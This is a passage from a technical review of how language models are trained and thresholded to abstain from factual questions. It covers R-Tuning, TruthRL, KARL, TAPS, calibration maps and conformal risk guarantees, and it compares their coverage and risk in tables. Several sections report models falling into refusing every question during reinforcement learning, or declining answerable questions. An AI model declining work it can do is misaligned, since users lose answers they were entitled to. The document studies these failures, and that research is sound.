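The supervised method in *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) has a model answer each training question once and checks the answer. It then fine-tunes the model to write the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if its original answer was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. At test time, "I am unsure" counts as an abstention.

A single attempt at a question is a crude test of what a model knows, because a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question becomes a training example of being sure. The researchers also tried a version that didn't require grading the answers. They sampled ten answers per question and attached "I am unsure" to the half of the questions with the most varied answers. This version generally worked better.

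The R-Tuning paper tested transfer by splitting MMLU and ParaRel, a set of factual questions, by subject, then training on half the subjects in each dataset and testing on the other half. It measured average precision (AP). To calculate AP, answers are ranked from most to least confident, accuracy is computed from the top of the list down to each correct answer, and those accuracies are averaged. The table gives AP on the new subjects after R-Tuning and after ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions.

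| Base model | ParaRel, new subjects | MMLU, new subjects |
|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 69.4% / 68.4% | 24.8% / 26.1% |
| LLaMA-7B | 74.6% / 78.1% | 68.7% / 66.4% |
| LLaMA-13B | 77.3% / 64.1% | 77.4% / 67.4% |

R-Tuning did better in four of the six comparisons, but only the largest model gained much. The test may also have been easy, since the two larger models scored about 9 points higher on MMLU's new subjects than on its familiar ones.

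The paper's best-known claim, that declining is a "meta-skill" independent of the task, rests mainly on another experiment, in which Zhang, Diao and colleagues trained on five datasets together and tested on HaluEval. R-Tuning again had a higher AP than ordinary fine-tuning. But HaluEval was the only unseen dataset in this experiment, and its questions come from HotpotQA, one of the five training sets. AP also rises when a model answers more questions correctly, and it doesn't depend on the threshold separating sure from unsure answers. A high AP therefore can't show that a model declines the right questions on a new subject, or the right number of them.

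In *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared ways of making three models abstain on four question sets from different fields. They found that methods fitted to a held-out set of questions relied on it too heavily and transferred poorly to other fields. They proposed having other language models probe each answer for gaps in knowledge.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that a model's responses to unfamiliar questions resemble the responses it saw for unfamiliar examples in fine-tuning. If those examples had confident answers, the model invents confident answers, and if they had "I don't know", it tends to write that. On this account, fine-tuning might transfer to new subjects because it gives the model a default response to unfamiliar input. That default could be useful on any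 subject, but the model might also use it when it knows the answer and only the format is new.

### A reward for declining

Reinforcement learning can train a model to abstain without a list, made in advance, of questions it can't answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability p of being right is above c/(1 + c), where c is the penalty for a wrong answer. Here c = 1, so the threshold is 0.5.

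The model is never told p. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to the same question and compares their rewards. The advantage of a response, which sets how strongly training encourages it, is

A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

In a group of G responses with T right and F wrong, the average reward is (T − F)/G. An abstention earns 0, so training encourages it when wrong answers outnumber right ones and discourages it in the opposite case. For example, 1 right answer, 5 wrong answers and 2 abstentions have an average reward of −0.5, so the abstentions score above the average and the wrong answers below it.

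When Wei and colleagues instead gave −1 to both abstentions and wrong answers, abstentions almost disappeared. With the three-way reward, Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% of the questions in CRAG, a factual question set that they used for training, and its right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. The model could consult retrieved documents in this test.

### When the model stops answering

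The same reward can teach a model to decline every question. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to train Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions (NQ), a set of factual questions. Accuracy dropped early in every run, and in the run with the smallest batches, the model soon abstained on 100% of questions. It then stopped learning because every response in a group earned 0, so none had an advantage over the others.

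Gao and colleagues trace this "abstention trap" to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Early in training, most of the groups that affect abstention are of this kind, and abstaining always gets a higher reward than answering in them. Changing the reward for abstention hardly helps. If a group has six wrong answers and two abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of √(6/2) = 1.73 whether its reward is 0 or −0.9, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference.

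Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, prove that collapse follows under certain conditions. Let v be the model's internal score for answering, so that it answers with probability σ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). In the simplest case, training changes v in proportion to

σ(v) × (1 − σ(v)) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

Here m is the average reward for answering the question and v₀ is the score before training. The term with β comes from a standard penalty for drifting away from the original model. As answers become rare, σ(v) approaches 0 and shrinks everything, including the penalty's pull back toward the old behavior, so the model gets stuck not answering.

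In their analysis, collapse occurs only if answering every training question loses points on average, the decision to answer depends on a mechanism shared across questions, and the model can abstain during training. The shared mechanism causes collapse because it carries what the model learns from hard questions over to easy ones. If each question had a separate score v, the model would learn to decline only the questions it should.

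The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the median stayed at 1.000. All three repetitions gave the same result. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the median fell just as quickly, stayed low for about 6,000 steps and then partly recovered. Both models had to choose between answering and refusing with their first token, which is more rigid than ordinary conversation.

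GRPO can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. If a group contains one answer and G − 1 abstentions, the answer's advantage is √(G − 1) when it is right and −√(G − 1) when it is wrong, regardless of the penalty. A penalty of 9 should produce an answering threshold of 0.9, but once answers are rare, training pushes the threshold toward 0.5.

Che and colleagues explain TruthRL's success by noting that its penalty is already 1 and that, with documents to consult, answering everything may not lose points on average. This explanation fits the runs with documents better than the runs without them, where the models were right on well under half of CRAG's questions and still didn't collapse. Wei and colleagues did see a near-collapse when they replaced the language model that graded the answers with a simple text-matching rule. The trained model then answered only 3.6% of questions, all incorrectly,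 and declined the rest. A strict rule marks some correct answers wrong, so answering presumably lost points on average.

Researchers have proposed two solutions. Che and colleagues propose making the model always answer, training its confidence much as RLCR does, and applying a confidence threshold afterward. Gao and colleagues keep abstention in the training but change the reward. Their method, KARL, samples eight responses to each question. If any of them is right, it gives +1 to right answers and −1 to both errors and abstentions. If none is right, it gives +1 to abstentions and −1 to errors. To avoid the trap, an initial stage uses this reward for half the questions and rewards only correctness for the rest.

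KARL's reward also lowers the bar for answering. Suppose the other seven responses are all attempts at the question, each with probability p of being right. Answering earns 2p − 1 on average, while abstaining earns 2(1 − p)⁷ − 1, so answering is better when

p > (1 − p)⁷

which holds for p above about 0.20. The threshold rises if some of the other responses are abstentions, but a model trained this way should answer more questions than one trained with TruthRL, and get more of them wrong.

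### From CRAG to other factual questions

Wei and colleagues trained only on CRAG and tested on NQ, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which, like HotpotQA, has questions that require combining facts. The next table shows their results converted to coverage followed by risk, rounded to whole percentages. "Before" is the original model when allowed to abstain. The correctness-only column gives only risk because those models answered at least 95% of the questions in every test.

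| Model and test | Before | Correctness only | R-Tuning | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without documents** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CRAG (training set) | 79 / 61 | 65 | 36 / 60 | 34 / 26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, NQ | 88 / 68 | 68 | 24 / 52 | 49 / 52 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | 85 / 71 | 66 | 20 / 42 | 35 / 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MuSiQue | 85 / 91 | 87 | 4 / 60 | 9 / 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CRAG (training set) | 85 / 53 | 57 | 65 / 60 | 55 / 30 |
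| Llama 3.1 8B, NQ | 93 / 53 | 53 | 68 / 62 | 75 / 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 88 / 61 | 60 | 50 / 54 | 52 / 36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MuSiQue | 75 / 86 | 84 | 30 / 85 | 24 / 66 |
| **With documents** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CRAG (training set) | 87 / 44 | 46 | 83 / 42 | 68 / 26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, NQ | 91 / 45 | 44 | 93 / 48 | 69 / 31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | 87 / 50 | 40 | 74 / 41 | 55 / 20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MuSiQue | 74 / 85 | 76 | 42 / 78 | 17 / 52 |
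| Llama 3.1 8B, CRAG (training set) | 92 / 47 | 40 | 82 / 41 | 76 / 26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, NQ | 96 / 53 | 41 | 97 / 49 | 79 / 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 94 / 52 | 37 | 94 / 49 | 67 / 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MuSiQue | 86 / 85 | 74 | 83 / 83 | 31 / 51 |

The correctness-only models are a useful comparison because they were trained on the same questions but almost never abstain. If the TruthRL models abstained at random and were no better at answering, their risk would match that of the correctness-only models. Their risk was lower in all 12 tests on new datasets, usually by a wide margin, so the TruthRL models abstained selectively.

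It is less clear how well the models chose when to abstain. Wei and colleagues' main score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. On MuSiQue without documents, it rose from −68.8 to −1.7 for Qwen, still below the 0 that declining every question would have scored. All four TruthRL scores on MuSiQue were negative. The threshold of 0.5 also didn't carry over reliably. If every answer had a better than even chance of being right, risk would stay below 50%, but it was above 50% in five of the 12 tests.

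This version of R-Tuning trained the model to reply "I don't know" to any question it had missed in all of 256 attempts. The model then abstained too rarely in one setting and too often in another. With documents, the Llama model declined 18% of CRAG's questions but only 3% of NQ's, although it would get about half of NQ wrong. Without documents, it declined 32% of NQ, and its remaining answers were wrong more often than before training. Fine-tuning itself caused part of the problem, since Llama also lost accuracy on NQ after ordinary fine-tuning on CRAG.

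The same thing happened to a greater degree on GSM8K. After training on CRAG, the R-Tuning model declined 91.3% of these math problems, though the original model had solved 83.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning on CRAG also cut accuracy on GSM8K to 16.3%, presumably by teaching the model to give short answers without working. After such a drop, declining most problems was reasonable, but the R-Tuning model was still bad at choosing which to answer, with a risk of 73% on the few it attempted. TruthRL had a coverage of 97.3% and a risk of 13.1%, compared with 99.3% and 16.4% before training.

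### From NQ to medicine, science and reasoning

Gao and colleagues trained models on NQ and tested them on a wider range of subjects. Besides TriviaQA and GSM8K, they used BioASQ (biomedicine), ARC-C (multiple-choice science) and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks). The format is the same as above. The correctness-only models answered at least 99.9% of the questions in every test.

| Model and test | Before | Correctness only | R-Tuning | TruthRL | KARL |
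|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, NQ (training set) | 94 / 59 | 44 | 43 / 43 | 46 / 25 | 59 / 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 99 / 27 | 23 | 64 / 14 | 68 / 9 | 77 / 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BioASQ | 100 / 44 | 34 | 34 / 19 | 43 / 9 | 67 / 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-C | 100 / 18 | 18 | 12 / 16 | 82 / 12 | 91 / 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 100 / 16 | 15 | – | 97 / 12 | 99 / 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BBH | 98 / 34 | 37 | – | 72 / 26 | 89 / 30 |
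| Qwen2.5 7B, NQ (training set) | 68 / 66 | 63 | 13 / 26 | 17 / 30 | 51 / 48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 83 / 40 | 36 | 40 / 11 | 48 / 18 | 69 / 25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, BioASQ | 78 / 45 | 39 | 25 / 8 | 32 / 22 | 65 / 34 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC-C | 99 / 11 | 12 | 55 / 4 | 92 / 9 | 98 / 11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 100 / 10 | 9 | – | 97 / 9 | 100 / 9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, BBH | 94 / 28 | 28 | – | 84 / 27 | 93 / 27 |

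The TruthRL models mostly declined a smaller share of questions in subjects where they could answer more correctly, which is the best sign of real transfer. Llama's coverage rose from 46% on NQ to 68% on TriviaQA, 82% on ARC-C and 97% on GSM8K, without any training on those datasets. Biomedicine is the exception. The correctness-only model did better on BioASQ than on NQ, but the TruthRL model answered a slightly smaller share of questions on BioASQ. Its risk there was only 9%, so it probably declined many questions it could have answered correctly.

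In two cases, the models abstained almost at random. Llama with R-Tuning declined 88% of the ARC-C questions, but its risk fell only from 18.1% to 15.6%. ARC-C was the only multiple-choice test, so the unfamiliar format may have led the model to say "I don't know," as it had learned to do for unfamiliar facts. Qwen with TruthRL declined 16% of the BBH questions, and its risk fell from 28.3% to 27.1%.

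RLKF, an older method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, failed in the opposite direction. After this training, Qwen seemed cautious on NQ, where it declined 43.2% of questions, but it declined only 1.7% of TriviaQA questions, and its wrong answers there rose from 33.3% to 56.6%.

KARL answered more questions than TruthRL in all ten tests on new datasets, as expected from its lower threshold for answering, and had a higher risk in eight of them. Whether this is an improvement depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, KARL scores higher than TruthRL on all six new tests of factual and science questions (TriviaQA, BioASQ and ARC-C, for two models). If a wrong answer loses three times as many, KARL scores higher on only two of the six. Gao and colleagues use a combined reliability score and say that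 KARL has the best score on every dataset, but in their table TruthRL scores higher for Qwen on ARC-C (91.1 versus 89.4).

Some of these abstentions contain an answer, because the researchers counted any response with a phrase such as "I don't know" as an abstention. When asked what would happen after farmers killed the local hawks, the TruthRL model replied that there would probably be more chickens, but that it didn't know the exact outcome. This counted as an abstention, though a reader might well take it as an answer, which would be wrong because the correct option was about mice and rats.

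Gao and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the training questions while keeping the subject fixed. KARL declined 0.5% of the NQ test questions, with a risk of 51%, when trained on NQ questions that the original Llama got right about 90% of the time. It declined 38.6%, with a risk of 30%, when trained on questions that Llama got right about 10% of the time. A model that rarely fails in training has few chances to learn to decline, so one trained on an easy subject may decline too rarely on a hard one.

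All the new test questions have right answers, so none of these results covers the false premises and missing details in AbstentionBench.

### Better answers or better declining

A model's confidence usually ranks its answers better than chance even before abstention training. Withholding the original model's least confident answers might therefore reduce risk as much as the training does. Testing this requires comparing the two methods at the same coverage, and neither Wei and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues report that comparison for their new datasets.

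Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, made this comparison with three models on NQ, PopQA and TriviaQA. They took the coverage c of each trained model and adjusted the confidence threshold of the original model until it answered the same share of questions. Risk at that coverage is

risk = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

where r₀ is the original model's share of wrong answers when it answers everything. G_ans measures improvement in the answers themselves. It is the number of wrong answers that training corrected, minus the number of right answers it spoiled, as a share of the questions answered. G_dis is rejection precision, the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. Withholding answers afterward changes none of them, so G_ans is 0 for selective answering.

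On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 7B's original answers were wrong 39.8% of the time. After TruthRL training, it answered 72.7% of the questions with a risk of 16.2%, compared with 22.1% for selective answering at the same coverage. The entire advantage came from better answers, with a G_ans of 6.1 points. TruthRL was slightly worse at choosing which questions to reject, with a rejection precision of 86.2% compared with 86.8% for selective answering.

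This selective answering used semantic entropy, which samples ten more answers, groups them by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread among the groups. With pₖ for the share of answers in group k, it is

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Answers with high entropy are the first to be withheld. The average rejection precision over all nine combinations of model and dataset was:

| Method | Rejection precision |
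|---|---|
| Selective answering by token probability | 59.5% |
| Selective answering by P(True) | 74.8% |
| Selective answering by semantic entropy | 84.6% |
| TruthRL | 84.3% |

TruthRL models learned when to abstain, in the sense that their choices were far better than those based on token probability. But their choices were no better than those from an outside measure applied to a model without abstention training. R-Tuning did worse than an outside measure. At the same coverage, its average risk was 29.0%, compared with 23.6% for selective answering by semantic entropy on the original model, which did better in all nine cases.

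If the benefit comes from better answers, one could train a model for correctness alone and withhold some of its answers afterward. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call this TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select", and use a probe on the model's hidden states to decide which answers to withhold. They compared it with TruthRL, which they trained with three rewards for abstaining. At matched coverage, TAPS had an average risk 1.5 points lower and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. It was about 5 points better on Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model, but 0.3 points worse on average on the other two models. In a further test on Qwen3-8B, adding a probe to TruthRL's answers sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage, so learning to abstain may have some benefit that the averages don't show.

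TAPS also lets people choose the coverage by moving a threshold. With TruthRL they would have to retrain the model, and even that may not change coverage much. Changing the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to +0.5 moved coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine cases. This would be expected if groups without any right answers drive the training, because the size of the reward makes no difference in those groups. Wei and colleagues, however, found that the same change raised abstention on CRAG from 15.4% to 33.7%. Their model could consult documents, so more of its groups probably contained right answers.

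None of the TAPS experiments trains on one dataset and tests on another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a separate model for each dataset, using only that dataset's training questions, and fitted each probe to graded answers from the same dataset. The near-tie in rejection precision was therefore measured only on questions from the same dataset used for training. On a new subject, TruthRL's choices about when to abstain might hold up better or worse than semantic entropy.

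Gao and colleagues' results suggest that the improvement in answers can transfer. Their correctness-only training on NQ cut Llama's risk on BioASQ from 44% to 34%, with no abstentions. Part of TruthRL's lower risk there could also come from better answers. The rest of the TAPS recipe is harder to transfer. Training for correctness often made Llama's token probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probe avoided this because the researchers refitted it after training, which would not be possible on a subject without graded answers. Semantic entropy needs no graded answers, but when TAPS used it, its average advantage over TruthRL was only 0.2 points.

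## Setting an answering threshold on one subject and using it on another

Before applying an answering threshold, people can use a correction map to turn the model's confidence into a better estimate of the chance that its answer is right. They fit both the map and the threshold on graded questions, so on a new subject they usually have to reuse the ones they fitted on other subjects.

### Fitting the map and the threshold

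Temperature scaling is the simplest correction map. It has a single parameter T, and it turns a confidence p into

p′ = σ( ln(p / (1 − p)) / T ), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A T above 1 pulls every confidence toward 0.5. Temperature scaling uses the T that makes the graded outcomes most probable. No value of T can move a confidence across 0.5, so temperature scaling could not turn 0.6 into 0.3, as subject B in the two-subject example requires. Platt scaling can, because it fits two numbers, a and b, in σ(a·p + b). Isotonic regression assumes no formula and fits the non-decreasing step function closest to the outcomes. This makes it more flexible, but also more likely to fit noise when there are few graded answers.

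A correction map estimates a(p), the share of answers at confidence p that are right. Using the map on a new subject assumes that a(p) is the same there. Wu and colleagues found GPT-4o well calibrated on medical questions but badly overconfident on obscure facts. A map fitted on the medical questions would hardly change GPT-4o's confidence values, so most of the overconfidence on obscure facts would remain.

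If the map is right, a threshold based on the penalty for a mistake, c/(1 + c), needs no further assumption. A threshold chosen to hit a target risk also requires the new subject to have a similar mix of confidences, as well as the same a(p), because the risk depends on how many answers fall at each confidence. New questions from the same source usually meet both conditions. In *Knowing When to Quit*, thresholds set on half of a test set to reach a chosen abstention rate came within an average of 1.2 percentage points of that rate on the other half.

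### What rescaling cannot repair

An increasing map f never reverses the order of two answers, since p₁ > p₂ implies f(p₁) ≥ f(p₂). At any given coverage, the system therefore withholds the same answers as before, apart from ties, and AUROC stays about the same.

*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3.2 3B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.301, so its wrong answers usually got more confidence than its right ones. Rescaling the scores without changing their order cannot fix this. Switching to a different signal could, since P(True), adjusted by comparison with the other answer options, reached an AUROC of 0.818 on the same questions.

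Rescaling can produce a low ECE even when stated confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Over 2,000 questions from four datasets, the same model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.510, where guessing would give 0.5. Temperature scaling with T = 17.6 put all the confidences between 0.44 and 0.56 and cut ECE from 0.170 to 0.047. Hedna and colleagues describe this as destroying the information that separates right answers from wrong ones, but the original confidences contained hardly any. The ECE is low because the rescaled confidences are all close to the model's accuracy of 57.6%.

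### One threshold for familiar and unfamiliar questions

Kamath and colleagues ran the founding experiment in 2020 with BERT, a small early language model that answers by marking words in a given passage. They trained it on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They picked one of five other datasets as "known" data, available for fitting, and another as "unknown" data, used only for testing. The test set was half SQuAD and half unknown data, and they averaged the results over all 20 pairs of known and unknown datasets.

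Answers to which the model gave a probability of 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time on the other datasets, so with a single threshold the model answered too many unfamiliar questions. The researchers therefore trained a calibrator, a separate classifier that predicts whether an answer is right. They used a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) and trained it on 1,600 SQuAD examples and 1,600 known ones. Its seven inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. Because it uses several inputs, the calibrator can change the order in which answers are ranked, which an increasing function of the model's probability alone cannot do.

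| Source of confidence | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| The same, with known data added to the model's training | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and known data | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of the original model's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

A calibrator trained only on SQuAD accounted for more than 5 of the 8 points gained at 80% accuracy. The known data helped most when it resembled the unknown data. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use snippets from web pages, were each useful as known data for the other, while no dataset helped much with HotpotQA.

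The calibrator seems to have worked mainly by telling kinds of text apart. Without passage length as an input, its coverage at 80% accuracy fell to 51.7%. When the test questions all came from one source, its advantage over the model's own probability almost disappeared. It mostly corrected how confident the model was on one dataset relative to another, and barely improved the ranking within each one. But telling the datasets apart was not enough by itself. A detector that only judged whether a question looked like SQuAD reached 37.9% coverage, because the model could answer many unfamiliar questions.

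These coverage figures don't test whether a threshold transfers, because they give the best coverage available at 80% accuracy on the test set, and finding that threshold requires the test set's own labels. The 80% is also an average across familiar and unfamiliar data. Among the questions the calibrator let the model answer, the model got 89.1% right on SQuAD and 59.6% right on the unknown data. A user who asked only unfamiliar questions would have faced an error rate of about 40%, twice the 20% target.

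### Moving a threshold between question sets

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and found that stating a threshold in the prompt had almost no effect. When the prompt offered "I abstain" as a reply, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. Moon therefore applied the threshold outside the model, to a P(True) corrected by isotonic regression, and transferred the correction and the threshold together.

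The score was 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, so a system beats total silence only if more than a share t of its answers are right. With maps fitted on graded questions from the same mixture of TriviaQA and PopQA used for testing, the system did so at all three thresholds:

| Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy of the answers | Score above always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
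| 0.5 | 46% | 71% | +0.092 |
| 0.75 | 17% | 82% | +0.012 |
| 0.9 | 4% | 89% | +0.001 |

When fitted on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, the system answered 29% of the questions and scored lower than it would have by always abstaining, so fewer than 75% of its answers were right. It also scored 0.071 lower than the models did when they chose for themselves whether to answer, with a prompt that simply offered "I abstain" as an option. When fitted on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, the system was too cautious, but it still scored 0.104 higher than the models' own choices at a threshold of 0.5 and about the same at 0.75.

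Difficulty probably explains the asymmetry. Moon sampled PopQA evenly from popular to obscure subjects, and a map learned on obscure facts will underestimate accuracy on ordinary trivia. A threshold set on hard questions rejects correct answers to easier ones, while a threshold set on easy questions lets through more errors on harder ones than the user asked for. The second case is more dangerous, and it happens when someone sets the threshold on a standard benchmark and then asks about a specialist subject.

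Thresholds can also transfer fairly well. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on LongFact and tested them on FactScore, both benchmarks of factual accuracy in longer texts. The results were less favorable than on LongFact, but the risk stayed broadly near the target, especially when the target was low. The two benchmarks involve much the same kind of writing, so this is an easier test than a move to another subject.

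### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal methods attach a statistical guarantee to the threshold. The version for selective answering starts with a risk limit α, such as 10%, and an allowed chance of failure δ, such as 5%. For each candidate threshold, it counts the graded questions the system would answer (n) and the errors among them (k). It then computes the Clopper–Pearson bound, the highest true error rate that is still reasonably consistent with seeing so few errors. This is the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution. The method picks the most permissive threshold whose bound is at most α, and the promise is

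P(risk on new questions ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

This holds however poor the confidence scores are. With bad scores the system just answers less.

The guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that shuffling the graded and new questions together would not change their joint probability. Random draws from one source satisfy this condition. The proof relies on it because the bound is on the error rate for the source of the graded questions. That bound limits the risk on new questions only if they have the same error rate, and questions from another subject may not.

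Even a change in the mix of questions can break the guarantee that risk stays within a set limit. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set thresholds on ARC-Challenge science questions with equal shares of easy, medium and hard ones, then tested them on a mix that was 50% hard and 17% easy. The risk exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama 3.1 8B.

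Some of the failure in those figures may come from defining difficulty by the same token probability that the threshold used. When difficulty was based on another model's scores, the rates were 31% and 36%. Even with no shift, the limit failed in 9% to 11% of trials, although δ was 5%. Possible causes are sampling noise in the measured risk and the search over 100 candidate thresholds, which makes it more likely that one passes by chance.

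Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions cut the failures to 2% or less for both models. This works when the mix of known groups changes, but not for a subject without graded questions, which has no threshold of its own.

Salem and colleagues also moved a threshold from MMLU-Pro to ARC-Challenge, again from a harder benchmark to an easier one, and the models again answered fewer questions. Llama answered 28.8%, compared with 69.5% under a threshold fitted on ARC-Challenge. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B answered none.

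Weighted versions try to restore the guarantee by counting each graded question according to how typical it is of the new subject:

w(x) = (frequency of x in the new subject) / (frequency of x in the old one)

They require unlabeled questions from the new subject to estimate the ratio, and an old set that contains some questions of every kind found in the new one. They also assume that questions with the same x are equally likely to be answered correctly in both subjects. If x were the full text of the question, this would be safe, but two subjects rarely share questions. In practice x has to be some summary, such as the model's confidence and the length of the question, and equal reliability at equal confidence is what failed for BERT. For Llama, weighting raised coverage on ARC-Challenge only from 28.8% to about 38%. (The comparison reports coverage and not risk, so it doesn't show whether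 the extra answers were safe.)

Another approach is to prepare for a shift in advance. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) sets a second threshold on data that stands in for the shift, then uses whichever threshold is stricter. With both α and δ at 10%, its monitor exceeded the risk limit in 4 of 27 tests on shifted data with one underlying model and 6 of 27 with another; fewer than 3 would be expected. Some environments exceeded the limit even though the average risks, 5.2% and 6.2%, were well below it.

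Many conformal methods offer a weaker guarantee, that the set of options they output will contain the right one in, say, 90% of cases. This limits how often the set misses the answer across all questions, but not the error rate among the questions a system chooses to answer. In *SHIFT-JEV*, systems built on such sets had risks of 24.5% and 12.1% under shift.

### Adapting without graded answers

Hedna and colleagues tried to correct stated confidence on new subjects without any labels. Their method, SECL, keeps training the model while it answers a stream of questions. A detector watches for a change in the entropy of the model's output, which suggests a new kind of question, and then starts a burst of 50 training questions. For each of these:

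1. The model answers and states a confidence c.
2. The original, untrained copy gives P(True) for that answer and for several alternatives. Comparing them yields a second estimate c*, which is less affected by the model's habit of agreeing with any answer it sees.
3. If c and c* differ by more than one step on a ten-step scale, training moves c toward c + 0.5 × (c* − c), with the difference capped at 0.15 in either direction.

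The stream had 500 questions each from GSM8K, MMLU, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, in that order. SECL trained on 6% to 26% of the questions and cut ECE over the whole stream by 56% to 78% in four small models. The table also gives the unweighted average ECE across the four datasets, calculated from the paper's results for each one.

| Model | ECE, whole stream | ECE, average of four datasets | AUROC, whole stream |
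|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.170 → 0.050 | 0.198 → 0.079 | 0.510 → 0.587 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.225 → 0.083 | 0.225 → 0.106 | 0.684 → 0.643 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.256 → 0.056 | 0.273 → 0.191 | 0.558 → 0.548 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.251 → 0.110 | 0.252 → 0.174 | 0.600 → 0.521 |

Averaged by dataset, the reduction in ECE is about 30% to 60%. The figure for the whole stream is larger because errors in opposite directions cancel when all the questions share the same bins. Gemma's ECE was 0.056 over the whole stream, but 0.356 on math, 0.210 on TruthfulQA and 0.144 on science. Calibration on science got worse for all four models. With the datasets in reverse order, ECE over the whole stream fell by 16% to 60%.

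Ranking got worse in three of the four models, so SECL is a poor basis for withholding answers. The signal it learns from, the adjusted P(True), would do better. It had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.72, but it requires about five extra checks per question.

SECL also needs some labels. Step 2 has a setting that differs between models, and each model uses the tested value with the lowest ECE. Measuring ECE requires graded answers. The method works only if P(True) is better calibrated than stated confidence. For Qwen 2.5 3B it wasn't (0.257 against 0.247), and finding that out on a new subject would require grading some answers.

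### How many graded questions a new subject needs

Grading some answers from the new subject avoids most of these assumptions. Fix a threshold, let the system answer, and grade n of its answers. If their true accuracy is A, then estimating it to within a margin m with 95% confidence takes about

n = 1.96² × A(1 − A) / m²

Estimating accuracy with a margin of error of 5 points takes 385 answered questions in the worst case, when accuracy is 50%, and about 140 when accuracy is near 90%. A system that answers half of the questions it receives needs twice as many to start with, but only the answered ones have to be graded.

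A five-point margin is loose for a reliable system, because an estimated accuracy of 90% could then mean an error rate anywhere from 5% to 15%. Narrowing the margin to 2 points takes about 865 questions. The answers used to choose the threshold also shouldn't be used to report its accuracy, because the search favors thresholds that scored well on them by chance.

Showing only that the risk is below a limit takes fewer graded answers. By the Clopper–Pearson bound, a fixed threshold meets a 10% limit with 95% confidence after 29 answers without an error, 46 with one error or 103 with five. This is why Salem and colleagues could certify nothing with 25 graded ARC-Challenge questions. Llama answered 27.7% of new questions with 50 graded ones, 55.9% with 100, 68.2% with 250 and 70.4% with 500. Adding the old MMLU-Pro questions to the pool raised the share answered when there were 25 or 50 graded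 ARC-Challenge questions, but lowered it from 100 onward. The pooled questions were also no longer exchangeable with the ones the system had to answer.

A correction map also needs labels, though a rough one needs only a few. Moon fitted maps for OLMo 3 7B on graded TriviaQA questions and tested them on a mixture of TriviaQA and PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, with 1 point for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. Without a map, P(True) averaged −0.89 points per question. The average rose to −0.04 with a map fitted on 100 questions, 0.02 with one fitted on 200, and 0.04 with one fitted on all 2,540.

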